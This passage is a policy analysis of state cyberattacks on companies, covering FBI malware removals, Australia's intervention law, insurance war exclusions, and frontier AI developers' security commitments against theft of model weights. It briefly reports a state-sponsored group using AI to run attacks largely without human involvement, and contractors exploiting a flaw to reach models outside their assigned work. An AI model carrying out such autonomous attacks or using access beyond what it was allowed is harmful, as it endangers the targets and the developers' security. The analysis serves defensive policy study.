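The government now also uses these methods against ordinary criminals. In November 2026 it removed malware called Gootloader from more than 100 servers after ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims (Phillips, 2026, *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*).

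### Salt Typhoon and the telephone companies

Government help came much later for American telephone companies. In autumn 2024 the public learned that Salt Typhoon, another Chinese state group, was inside several of them. It had taken customers' call records, listened in on some people in politics and government, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. Anne Neuberger, a White House cybersecurity official, thought the campaign had probably been under way for one to two years. By the end of December she counted nine American companies among the victims.

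The FBI and CISA investigated, and that December they and other agencies published advice on how to secure telephone networks. The companies had to expel the hackers themselves. No single command could have done it, because the intruders were using the companies' own equipment and staff accounts across very large networks. At one company, Neuberger said, a single administrator's account gave access to more than 100,000 routers.

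One reason for the delay is that the federal agency CISA has no direct view of the companies' systems, and their cooperation with it is voluntary. The security firms they hire often see an attack first, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Statecraft and Strategy Under the Eroding Monopoly of Cyber Intelligence*. One such firm, FireEye, revealed the SolarWinds espionage.

In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications companies, ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law already required them to secure their networks. That November, under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling and said it preferred voluntary cooperation. By then the Treasury had sanctioned a Chinese company for its part in the intrusions.

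### Australia's power of last resort

In peacetime, American agencies cannot take over a company's defence just because the company is doing it badly. Australia's government has had that power since 2 December 2021. It sought the power partly because an unnamed company had refused help with a cyberattack. iTnews reported in June 2021 that the head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's equivalent of the NSA, argued for the law after that refusal.

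The law covers critical infrastructure and has three levels, which the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *Government Assistance* sets out.

| Power | What the government can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Make the company describe the incident | The government needs the information to decide whether to go further |
| Direction | Order the company to take a particular step | The company is unwilling or unable to respond properly, and the order is necessary, proportionate and technically feasible |
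| Intervention | Have the signals agency act on the company's systems itself | The conditions for a direction, plus proof that a direction would not work and the agreement of the prime minister and the defence minister |

The government can use any of the three powers only when an incident seriously threatens the country's stability, defence or security and no other regulator can deal with it. The minister must consult the company before using the second or third, but doesn't need its consent. A company that obeys a direction gets immunity from civil lawsuits. An independent inspector-general oversees interventions, and Parliament receives yearly figures on how often the government uses the powers.

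Michelle McGuinness, the national cyber security coordinator, said the government had never used any of these powers, according to Capital Brief's *Cyber boss says new government powers will only be used after catastrophic*. In December 2025, Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Consultation on the Independent Review* (2025) still described them as "untested".

An unused power can still affect what companies do. Risky.Biz's *Australia puts “critical infrastructure” on war footing* argued that, without firm evidence of a threat, business leaders tend to put their duty to shareholders ahead of national security. A formal order changes that, because directors can then tell shareholders they had no choice. How often this has happened in private is unknown.

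Technology companies opposed the law. Amazon's cloud business and Google said it could worsen the response to an incident. Cisco pointed out that cloud companies use the same systems and security teams for customers in many countries, so an Australian agency working on them could affect organisations with no connection to Australia (iTnews' *Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco, Salesforce alarmed at security incident response takeover by govt*). AI developers that serve customers around the world from shared data centres could make the same objection.

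The safeguards may also make the intervention power slow to use. In 2026 the Australian government complained that it struggled to use a separate power to direct companies, partly because the minister must first rule out every other regulator. The Department of Home Affairs' *Proposed amendments to the Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026) says this condition causes delay and invites legal argument. The intervention power has a similar condition and also requires two more ministers to agree. Banks and other companies have asked who would contact them in a crisis and what would trigger the powers. Global Shield Australia wants regular exercises to settle these questions before a crisis.

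The law may not cover frontier AI developers. It covers data storage and processing, but Global Shield Australia found that it did not properly cover the data centres that train and host the most capable models, and did not cover the models themselves at all. Slay (2026), in *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*, wrote that, of the jurisdictions she compared, only Singapore had intervention powers as strong as Australia's. The European Union and Britain relied more on supervising companies.

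### Why companies may not strike back

An American company can't lawfully do to its attackers what the FBI did to Volt Typhoon. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to enter someone else's computer without authorisation and take information or do damage. The act makes no exception for victims of an attack, but it does exempt authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

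The router cases show why the ban exists. QTFY could make an attack appear to come from a computer near its target, so a company that struck back at the apparent source might disable a neighbour's router without affecting the hackers.

Some people argue that if the government forbids a company to disable a server that is attacking it, the government has a duty to disable the server itself. Reiber, a former Pentagon cyber official, came to a similar view because defending the country is the legal responsibility of the government and the military. He argued that in a cyber conflict the government should carry the risk and should not ask companies to endanger themselves if it has other means.

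The argument that a government owes companies protection because it bans them from hacking back is a good political one, but it has little support in American law. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the constitution generally gives nobody a right to government protection from private violence. It made an exception for people such as prisoners, whom the state has prevented from looking after themselves. A company under attack has a much weaker claim to this exception, because the ban only stops it from entering other people's computers and leaves it free to do what it likes on its own network. The argument therefore supports a government duty to disrupt attackers abroad, but it doesn't entitle a company to have the government patch its systems.

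Another answer is to relax the ban. In 2017 and 2019, Representative Tom Graves proposed letting victims leave their own networks to identify and disrupt an intruder, after notifying the FBI, but Congress passed neither bill. In 2025, Representative David Schweikert proposed reviving letters of marque, the licences that governments once gave to privateers, for use against cybercriminals. The idea has advanced furthest in the presidential memorandum of August 2026, which doesn't extend to operations against states.

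### Who answers for mixed action

In *Public-Private Cybersecurity* (2017), the law professor Kristen Eichensehr argued that the United States had drifted into a system in which companies did work that people normally expect of a government. Companies took down networks of hijacked computers, found and fixed dangerous software flaws, publicly blamed foreign states for attacks, and defended private networks against those states.

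Lawyers have long worried about governments hiring private contractors to run prisons or fight wars, but in those cases a contract at least sets out what the contractor may do. Eichensehr argued that in cybersecurity there is often no contract, because companies decide for themselves which public jobs to take on. This makes it harder to protect the accountability, transparency and fair treatment that public law is supposed to secure. In 2014, for example, Microsoft got a court order to take over internet domains that criminals were using and mistakenly cut off large numbers of legitimate customers, who had no say in the order.

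The FBI's removals meet her standards fairly well. A judge approved each one, the FBI tested its commands on the routers and on PlugX beforehand, and it later published what it had done. But the judge heard only from the government, and owners could not object until the deletion was over. The arrangement between Google and the NSA meets her standards less well, because neither Google's users nor the public could find out what it contained. Google agreed to the arrangement, but a company's consent is a weaker justification when the company holds other people's data.

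### Comparing the cases

| Case | Attacker | Legal basis | Did the owner agree? | Scale | Left to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2010 | Hackers from China | Agreement with the NSA | Yes | One company | Repairs and future defence |
| Exchange servers, 2021 | Chinese state group, according to Microsoft | Court approval | No, told afterwards | Hundreds of servers | Install the fix, look for other malware |
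| Volt Typhoon routers, 2023 | China | Court approval | No, told afterwards | Hundreds of routers | Replace old routers |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | Hackers paid by China | Nine warrants | No, told afterwards | About 4,258 computers and networks | Update software |
| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | China | None needed for advice | Companies ran their own response | At least nine companies | Expel the hackers |
| Operation Masquerade, 2026 | Russian military intelligence | Court approval | No, told afterwards | Routers in more than 23 states | Update or replace routers |
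| QTFY platforms, 2026 | Chinese state-sponsored group | Court-approved seizure of domains | Not needed, as the domains served the hackers | A worldwide network | Clean infected devices |
| Australian intervention power | Any | Statute | Not required | No known use | Depends on the order |

The FBI acted without the owners' consent where one standard command would work on every machine and nobody needed to understand the owner's business. Google and the telephone companies had to get patient intruders out of large, complicated networks. That takes people who know the network, and the companies kept control of the work. An AI developer with a spy in its systems would be in the same position. It could expect advice and intelligence from the government, but the FBI's record of cleaning routers is little guide to whether anyone could clean out the developer's network for it.

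The government could reach many more machines at once than any company could, but it could not keep them secure afterwards. Almost every operation left work for the owner, and in the router cases the owner could undo the government's fix by pressing a button.

These cases are few, and they are known because someone chose to publish them. Most details of the FBI's removals come from the department that carried them out, which had an interest in announcing successes. The public would be less likely to hear about a botnet that the FBI failed to dismantle, or a company that asked the NSA for help and didn't get it. The record also omits attacks that an agency stopped quietly, perhaps by warning the target or disabling a server abroad, so it can't be used to estimate how often such help works.

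## Courts, regulators and insurers: who bears the loss from a state attack

Settlements, court rulings and insurance policies show who pays for the damage when no agency stops a state attack in time. They are clearer evidence than intelligence operations because they become public more often.

### Equifax and the Chinese army

In 2017 hackers stole the names and birth dates of at least 147 million people from Equifax, an American credit bureau, along with nearly as many Social Security numbers. In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal regulators and 50 states and territories, rising to $700 million if the initial payment was too small to compensate consumers. The United States charged four members of the Chinese army with the theft in February 2020, seven months after the settlement.

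The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, alleged basic security failures at Equifax. According to the FTC (2019), the company's security team learned of a critical software flaw in March 2017 and ordered staff to fix every affected system within 48 hours, but nobody checked that they had. One database went unfixed until July, when the team noticed suspicious traffic. By then, the hackers had found a file of administrators' passwords in plain text, and they could move on to other databases because Equifax had not separated them from each other.

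The intruders were skilled at hiding. They allegedly sent their traffic through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries and wiped log files every day, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud*. But they got in through a flaw that Equifax knew about and had told its staff to fix.

The FTC alleged that Equifax had not taken "reasonable steps" to secure its network. That standard applies to the company's conduct, whoever the attacker is. The settlement therefore implies that an attack by a state does not excuse poor basic security.

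The Equifax case has weaknesses as a precedent. Because Equifax settled, no court tested the allegations. The regulators also reached their deal more than six months before prosecutors charged the Chinese officers, so they never had to respond publicly to the argument that a company can't be expected to resist an army. They would probably have rejected it, since an ordinary criminal could have used the same unfixed flaw.

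The Justice Department treated Equifax as a victim. It charged the officers with stealing the company's trade secrets as well as people's data, and praised the company's help with the investigation. The two positions are compatible because a company can be the victim of a crime and still have failed the people whose data it held.

The settlement made Equifax pay for some of the harm to others, but it is hard to say how much. Consumers could receive at most $425 million from the fund, or about $2.90 for each person affected. The rest of the settlement went to the states and to a federal civil penalty. Equifax also had to accept outside assessments of its security every two years and yearly certification by its board. Pipeline companies had to accept similar requirements after the Colonial attack.

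### An attack that ordinary care would not have stopped

The rule is harder to apply to the drug maker Merck, one of the largest victims of NotPetya. Merck used a Ukrainian accounting program called M.E.Doc to send tax data to the Ukrainian government. By April 2017 hackers had broken into the software maker's systems and were hiding back doors in its updates. Merck's server in Ukraine automatically checked for updates and installed them. The hackers' messages looked like routine update checks, and antivirus tools did not detect them.

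Unlike Equifax, which was breached because it failed to install an update, Merck was infected by an update it did install. A company can't realistically inspect the code of every supplier it trusts, so a regulator that required only reasonable steps could hardly blame Merck for letting the malware in. This account of the infection comes from Merck's own investigation, though the insurers' consultant agreed that the malware had entered through M.E.Doc.

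The spread of NotPetya through Merck's network is less clearly excusable than its entry. It infected about 10,000 machines within 90 seconds, about 20,000 within five minutes, and eventually more than 40,000. The FTC had faulted Equifax for failing to separate parts of its network, and one could ask why a server in Ukraine was able to infect so much of a global company. Applying the rule fairly would mean judging the entry and the spread separately.

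The rule also gives outsiders no claim against a company that was careful. If Merck took every reasonable step, they bear their own losses unless a contract or an insurance policy covers them.

### Merck and Mondelez against their insurers

Merck put its losses from NotPetya at $1.4 billion and claimed on its property insurance. Its "all risks" policies covered any damage they didn't specifically exclude, and they defined physical damage to include corrupted data and software. Together they provided up to $1.75 billion of cover above a $150 million deductible. In August 2018 most of the insurers refused to pay. They relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government in peace or war, and on the finding of their consultant, Kroll, that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack.

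Many of the insurers later settled, but eight were still fighting when the case reached the appeal court, with $699,475,000 at stake. They accepted that "warlike" might not fit but argued that "hostile" covered anything a government did out of ill will. The Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court rejected that argument in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023) and held that the exclusion required military action. Under New Jersey law, an insurer must prove that an exclusion applies, and courts read exclusions narrowly.

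The judges drew on a century of earlier cases. Courts had let insurers refuse to pay for a passenger who died when a German submarine sank the *Lusitania*, and for a milk plant near Saigon that burned down after an aircraft dropped a flare during military operations. But they had made insurers pay for a Pan Am airliner that hijackers blew up in 1970. The judges thought an attack on a maker of accounting software was too far removed from any military objective for the war exclusion to apply. The trial judge had added that insurers knew states were carrying out cyberattacks and could have changed their policy wording, but hadn't.

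The ruling is weakest where it describes the attack as wholly outside any armed conflict, because Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine while backing an armed conflict there. The judges also declined to define which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover, so an insurer could still argue that a different attack was close enough to a war.

The parties disputed whether Russia was responsible for the attack, but the court did not decide the question because the exclusion would not have applied even if it was.

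New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed to hear the insurers' appeal, but Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, just before the argument, as Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) reported. The terms are confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). The $1.4 billion in the headlines is the loss Merck claimed rather than the amount it received.

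Mondelez, which makes Oreo biscuits, had a similar dispute with Zurich American Insurance. It said it had lost 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops to NotPetya, and claimed $100 million on a property policy. Zurich refused to pay, citing the same kind of exclusion. Wood (2022), in *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*, reported that the companies settled on the day their two-week trial was due to end. They didn't disclose the terms either.

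These cases show who had to pay, but they are poor evidence about who should have prevented the attack. All-risks insurance generally pays even if the policyholder was careless, unless there was fraud or other deliberate misconduct. The judges therefore had no reason to ask who could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost. The Equifax settlement is somewhat better evidence because the regulators examined the company's care, but they did not consider whether the government could have stopped the Chinese army for less.

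### The Lloyd's exclusions

Insurers responded by rewriting their policies. In August 2022, Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers sell cover under common rules, announced that from March 2023 every standalone cyber policy sold there must exclude certain attacks by states. According to Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026), a policy must at least exclude losses from war and from state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. It must also set out how the parties will decide whether a state was responsible.

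The rule exists because one attack could produce too many claims at once. An insurer can limit its flood losses by covering houses in different regions, but this doesn't work for cyberattacks when customers in every region use Windows and the same few cloud companies.

The requirement is a minimum, and insurers have met it in different ways. Turk (2024) sorted the clauses into types for Lloyd's in *State backed cyber attack wordings*. The five types below leave out the clauses that Lloyd's has banned or allowed only for a limited time. "Covered" means only that the exclusion doesn't apply, and the rest of the policy may still limit the claim.

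| Type | State attack that harms one company | State attack that cripples a country | State cyberattack as part of a war | New policies since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| 2 | Covered | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| 3 | Covered | Excluded in that country, covered elsewhere | Excluded | Allowed |
| 4 | Covered | Excluded in that country, covered elsewhere | Excluded in the warring countries, covered elsewhere | Banned |
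| 5 | Covered | As type 2 or 3, but the test is whether the country responds with force and its infrastructure suffers broadly | Excluded | Allowed |

Craig Dunn of the insurance broker Aon said in The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit* that most insurers did not intend to exclude an attack like the one on Sony, and were generally happy to cover events that affect individual companies. A company with a type 1 clause would have no cover for such an attack.

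A repeat of NotPetya would be harder to classify. Under *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, a model clause from the Lloyd's Market Association, the insurers' trade body, dated January 2023, coverage would depend on how the attack related to the fighting in Ukraine. If it was part of a war, the insurer could refuse the whole claim, including for computers in New Jersey. If it was not part of a war but did major damage to Ukraine's essential services, the insurer could refuse only the losses on computers in Ukraine. The difference could have been worth hundreds of millions of dollars to Merck, which had most of its business outside Ukraine.

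Nobody knows how courts will read the new clauses, which the law firm Simmons & Simmons called largely untested. It asked, for example, how long a country's security must be impaired before the exclusion applies. Many insurers outside Lloyd's still use wording close to a clause from before the Second World War. Simmons & Simmons also thought an English court might well decide a case like Merck's differently, so companies with policies under English law can't rely much on the American ruling.

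### When attribution decides who pays

Under a type 1 clause, a claim can depend entirely on whether a state was behind the attack. Under the other types, the exclusion applies only if the attack is attributed to a state and is also part of a war or does severe damage to a country.

An early model clause, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* from November 2021, relied mainly on whether the government of the country where the affected computers were located had attributed the attack to another state. Until that government did so, the insurer could draw its own reasonable conclusion about who was responsible, and during that time "no loss shall be paid". If the government took unreasonably long or never named anyone, the insurer had to prove with other evidence that a state was responsible.

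The American and British governments did not blame Russia for NotPetya until the year after the attack. For a company with thousands of disabled computers, that delay could matter as much as the attribution itself.

The later model clauses are more favourable to policyholders. The insurer and the company must both consider whatever reasonable evidence is available, which may include an official announcement, and the insurer still has to prove that the exclusion applies. The clauses no longer bar payment while attribution is pending. Jenner & Block's *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents* notes that some versions omit the paragraph on attribution. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) is more favourable to the insurer, which may rely on its own reasonable inference about who was responsible if the affected country hasn't blamed anyone.

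When a government publicly names the state behind an attack, it helps to deter the next one, but it also gives the victim's insurer evidence for refusing the claim. A company whose policy strictly excludes state attacks would therefore have reason to hope that officials stay silent, and perhaps to be less helpful to investigators.

An insurer may also struggle to prove in court that a state was behind an attack. Governments often keep their best evidence secret, as the FBI did in the Sony case, so the insurer may have to rely on a press statement and a consultant's report.

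### Terrorism insurance as a model for a public backstop

If insurers won't cover the worst state attacks, the government could promise to bear part of the loss. The United States already does this for terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, insurers began to exclude terrorism from business policies. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and commits the government to sharing large losses with them.

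The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) explains how the government and insurers share losses from terrorism. Federal money becomes available only if the insurance industry's losses from certified terrorism exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned the year before in the relevant kinds of insurance. Above that, the government pays 80% and the insurer 20%, until total losses reach $100 billion.

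Suppose an insurer earned $1 billion in premiums and then faces $700 million in terrorism claims. It pays the first $200 million and 20% of the remaining $500 million, so it bears $300 million and the government bears $400 million. The Treasury can recover some of its spending afterwards. Because the insurer bears a large share of the loss, it still has a reason to ask its customers about their security, which limits moral hazard.

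GAO, the federal audit office, found that the scheme had helped stabilise the market and that insurers would probably limit cover without it. But the scheme is poorly suited to state cyberattacks. It can pay for cyber losses only if the Treasury secretary, after consulting two other cabinet members, certifies the attack as terrorism. The attackers must have caused damage in the United States and must have been trying to coerce its population or government.

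By that definition, the theft from Equifax would not qualify, because the thieves were collecting information and made no demands. NotPetya probably would not qualify either, because its target was Ukraine. The attack on Sony is the most likely of the three to qualify, because the attackers threatened cinemas, but Sony's reported costs were far below the $200 million at which federal payments begin. The scheme also reimburses insurers only for claims they pay, so the government pays nothing if a war exclusion lets the insurer refuse the claim.

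Proposals for a separate federal cyber backstop have made little progress. In September 2025 Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, argued for one outside the terrorism scheme (Friedman, 2025, *House Homeland Security Chair Garbarino identifies need to create federal backstop*). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, made a similar case to the Treasury in May 2026. It argued that terrorism was probably only a fraction of the cyber risk that companies wanted to insure, and that private reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) could not remove the limits on the market (FDD, 2026). Its programme would focus on risks that policies already cover, so as described it would strengthen the ordinary cyber market but leave out the state attacks that insurers now exclude.

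Congress has concentrated on renewing TRIA, which expires at the end of 2027. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it to 2034 (Snape, *The hidden coverage gaps behind America's terrorism backstop*). The Senate passed its own version on 28 September, when the two chambers had yet to reconcile their bills (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren supported the renewal but considered cyber risk unresolved (Recamara, *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business*, 2026).

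The private market for cyber insurance is small relative to the problem. The Treasury counted $1.9 trillion of cyber cover in 2025, measured by the most that insurers could have to pay, compared with $159 trillion of property cover eligible for the terrorism scheme. A backstop that works through insurance policies helps only companies that have bought them.

### Jaguar Land Rover

Britain improvised a response when a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover from the start of September 2025 until early October. Suppliers that depended on the company's orders began to run short of cash. In late September the government promised to guarantee a £1.5 billion loan from a commercial bank, which the company would have five years to repay.

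The government has not attributed this attack to a state, so we can't tell from it how Britain would treat the victim of a state attack. But it shows that a government may step in without knowing or caring who the attacker was. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that assesses the severity of cyber incidents, estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. As with Colonial Pipeline, one company's trouble became a national concern because it harmed other people.

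The guarantee also cost taxpayers less than its headline amount, because they lose money only if Jaguar Land Rover fails to repay the bank. Under the American terrorism scheme, by contrast, the government pays part of the claims.

TRIA's advantage is that insurers and their customers know the terms beforehand. After an improvised rescue, every large employer can hope for similar treatment without first buying insurance or meeting a security standard. Small companies have much less reason to hope for this, since few people outside them would notice if they failed.

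### Paying for a stolen file

Money can replace laptops and make up for lost production, but it does much less for stolen information. The Equifax settlement paid for services that warn victims when someone misuses their identity, but the thieves still have Social Security numbers that most victims will keep for life.

The same is true of model weights. A payment could cover the cost of training a new model, but it would not stop the thief from running the stolen one, and the people harmed with it might never learn where it came from.

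An AI developer may not even get the payment. The 2021 model clause applied to state attacks that disrupt or destroy information but did not list copying. The January 2023 clause does, so an insurer using it could refuse a claim for stolen weights if a state took them as part of a war or if the theft seriously damaged the country's security or defence. The insurer would have stronger grounds to refuse if the stolen model were more dangerous. The exclusion would not apply to a theft of little military importance, but the policy might not cover the value of the weights anyway.

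## What AI developers promise and how well they are protected against states

Insurance payments cannot recover stolen model weights, so a developer's best protection is to prevent the theft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy for managing the most serious risks from their models, including model theft. None of them unconditionally promises to keep out a capable state that targets it specifically.

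### Anthropic's plan and its recommendations for everyone

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026 and separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

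| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan for security | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Roughly SL4, depending on who the strongest plausible attackers are |
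| Automate or dramatically speed up research in key fields, including AI itself | Research into unusual security methods, and full logs of critical AI development that AI tools search for threats | Roughly SL4, against attackers that include teams backed by top-tier states |

Since May 2025, Anthropic has used a set of safeguards that it calls ASL-3. The number doesn't refer to a level on RAND's scale.

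Protection against states appears almost entirely in the right-hand column, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. When Anthropic announced the rewrite, it also cited RAND's view that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community (Kim, 2026, *Anthropic Unveils RSP Version 3 with Major AI Safety Overhaul*).

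Anthropic makes firm commitments in two situations, both involving a model that can automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own work until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its work until it does. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. It has made no firm commitment about defending against states in the most likely case, a close race among companies with uneven security.

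This is the assurance problem that Rosenzweig described, in which a company would contribute its share if it could trust the others to contribute theirs. But the argument explains why a company won't pause better than it explains why a company won't guard its weights. A developer that pauses falls behind by definition, while one that improves its security falls behind only to the extent that the measures cost money or slow down its researchers, although at SL4 they start to do both. The chance that a thief will turn to another developer would be a better reason to want a common standard.

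The recommended security level may be too low. A model that could automate AI research would surely be a top priority for a rival state, and defending against top-priority state operations requires SL5. Anthropic adds that the requirement should depend on which strong attackers remain outside a credible safety regime, because those inside it needn't treat each other as threats. If China joined such a regime, for example, developers could aim for a lower security level. That would save a lot, but it would mean trusting a state not to steal something extremely valuable.

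### Insiders working for a state

States can also recruit or plant employees. Anthropic's earlier policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard should stop. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to cover all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders (Anthropic 2026, list of policy changes). Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

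The timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic lowered its security standard because it was about to miss it. Anthropic said instead that it was concerned about large numbers of people using a model to make weapons, and that these people were more likely to get round the model's refusals than to steal its weights. It also thought employees added little to this risk because few of them could steal the weights.

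That reasoning is plausible for amateurs seeking help with a weapon. It does not cover a state that wants to use the model itself for spying or military research, and such a state only has to succeed once. Whatever its motive, a company that had promised to stop most insiders who work for foreign governments dropped that promise shortly before it would have applied.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

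OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* calls for stronger security once a model reaches "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. It lists the kinds of controls OpenAI would use, such as restricted access and several layers of defence, but does not tie them to a level on RAND's scale. Outsiders therefore have trouble telling which attackers OpenAI has committed to stopping.

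Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* used RAND's security levels (SL). It recommended roughly SL2 for models that give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can automate it. SL2 would leave models that can help with weapons or cyberattacks exposed to organised criminals as well as states.

Both companies also made their promises depend on what other developers did. Google DeepMind presented its levels as recommendations for the industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Although the three policies were written for different models and in different terms, each allows the company to relax its commitments if its rivals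 do less.

### What the law requires in Europe and California

A legal duty could remove that way out because it would also bind developers' rivals. Current rules mostly require developers to describe their security and let them decide how strong it should be.

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. For the most capable models, a signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers it means to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do.

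A developer that expects a foreign intelligence service to try to steal its weights should therefore count that service among the threats it guards against. But the code does not explicitly list states, and it lets each company judge which threats to expect. A draft from March 2025 had set SL3 as the minimum. The code exempts any model less capable than one already free to download.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised copying or changes by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum security standard and doesn't specify which attackers companies must defend against. A company could therefore comply even if its framework openly excluded attacks by states, as long as it followed that framework.

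SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A foreign spy agency might therefore copy a model and use it to look for software flaws for years without causing a reportable incident. This seriously limits the law's usefulness for warning other developers. Pipeline operators, by contrast, must report an intrusion to CISA within 24 hours even if nobody is hurt.

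Anthropic says in a footnote to its voluntary public policy that it handles the requirements of SB 53 and other legal duties in separate compliance documents. The policy is therefore not a full account of what Anthropic does to obey these laws, and a gap in it doesn't prove that the company has broken them.

### Anthropic's own account in August 2026

Under its new policy, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. The second report, published on 14 August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers February to July. A security blogger's commentary, also titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), discusses the report's appendix on weight security.

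Anthropic designed the ASL-3 protections to stop cybercriminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It placed sophisticated insiders "out of scope", along with states that use novel combinations of flaws nobody else knows about. It said that no frontier developer, itself included, could reliably stop these attackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Anthropic did not consider its security good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and said it was investing heavily to improve it.

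The exclusion covers only some state attacks. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic aimed to stop state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods, but not those that specifically target the company. Good ordinary security helps against untargeted attacks, but a leading developer's model is the sort of target for which a state would use its best tools.

Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, for three reasons.

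- It keeps adding computing capacity from several providers whose security varies, so there are more places to defend.
- AI models are improving faster than defences, and attackers can use the models too.
- As developers check their customers more carefully and make models harder to imitate, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

Some evidence supports the second reason. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group used AI to run attacks largely without human involvement. By September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), this method had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals. RAND based its five levels on what each class of attacker could do in 2024. If criminals can now do what only state groups did before, a company that met SL3 two years ago may no longer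 meet it, even if its security has not changed.

Anthropic's risk report lists ten protective measures. Two people must approve access to the weights, staff can run only permitted software, and holders of powerful cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its systems. RAND introduces hardware limits of that kind at SL4, so a company can be at a low level overall and still have adopted a measure from a higher one. Outsiders can't tell how good Anthropic's version is, because the company blacked out its caveats on six of the ten measures and did not identify which six.

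There are good reasons to hide such details from attackers, and Anthropic shares the complete report with at least 200 employees. Its policy also provides for outside reviewers to read a nearly complete version, but requires this only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate AI research, or when the trust that oversees the company asks for it. A separate outside review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its security works.

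### What smaller incidents reveal

Developers' ordinary controls have lapsed several times. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic shut off their access within 90 minutes of learning of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took model weights or customer data or broke into the core network.

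Using a model without permission is far less serious than copying it, and the response was fast. Even so, Anthropic found out from someone else, and the people involved were contractors, not spies. A patient state attacker would take more care to avoid detection.

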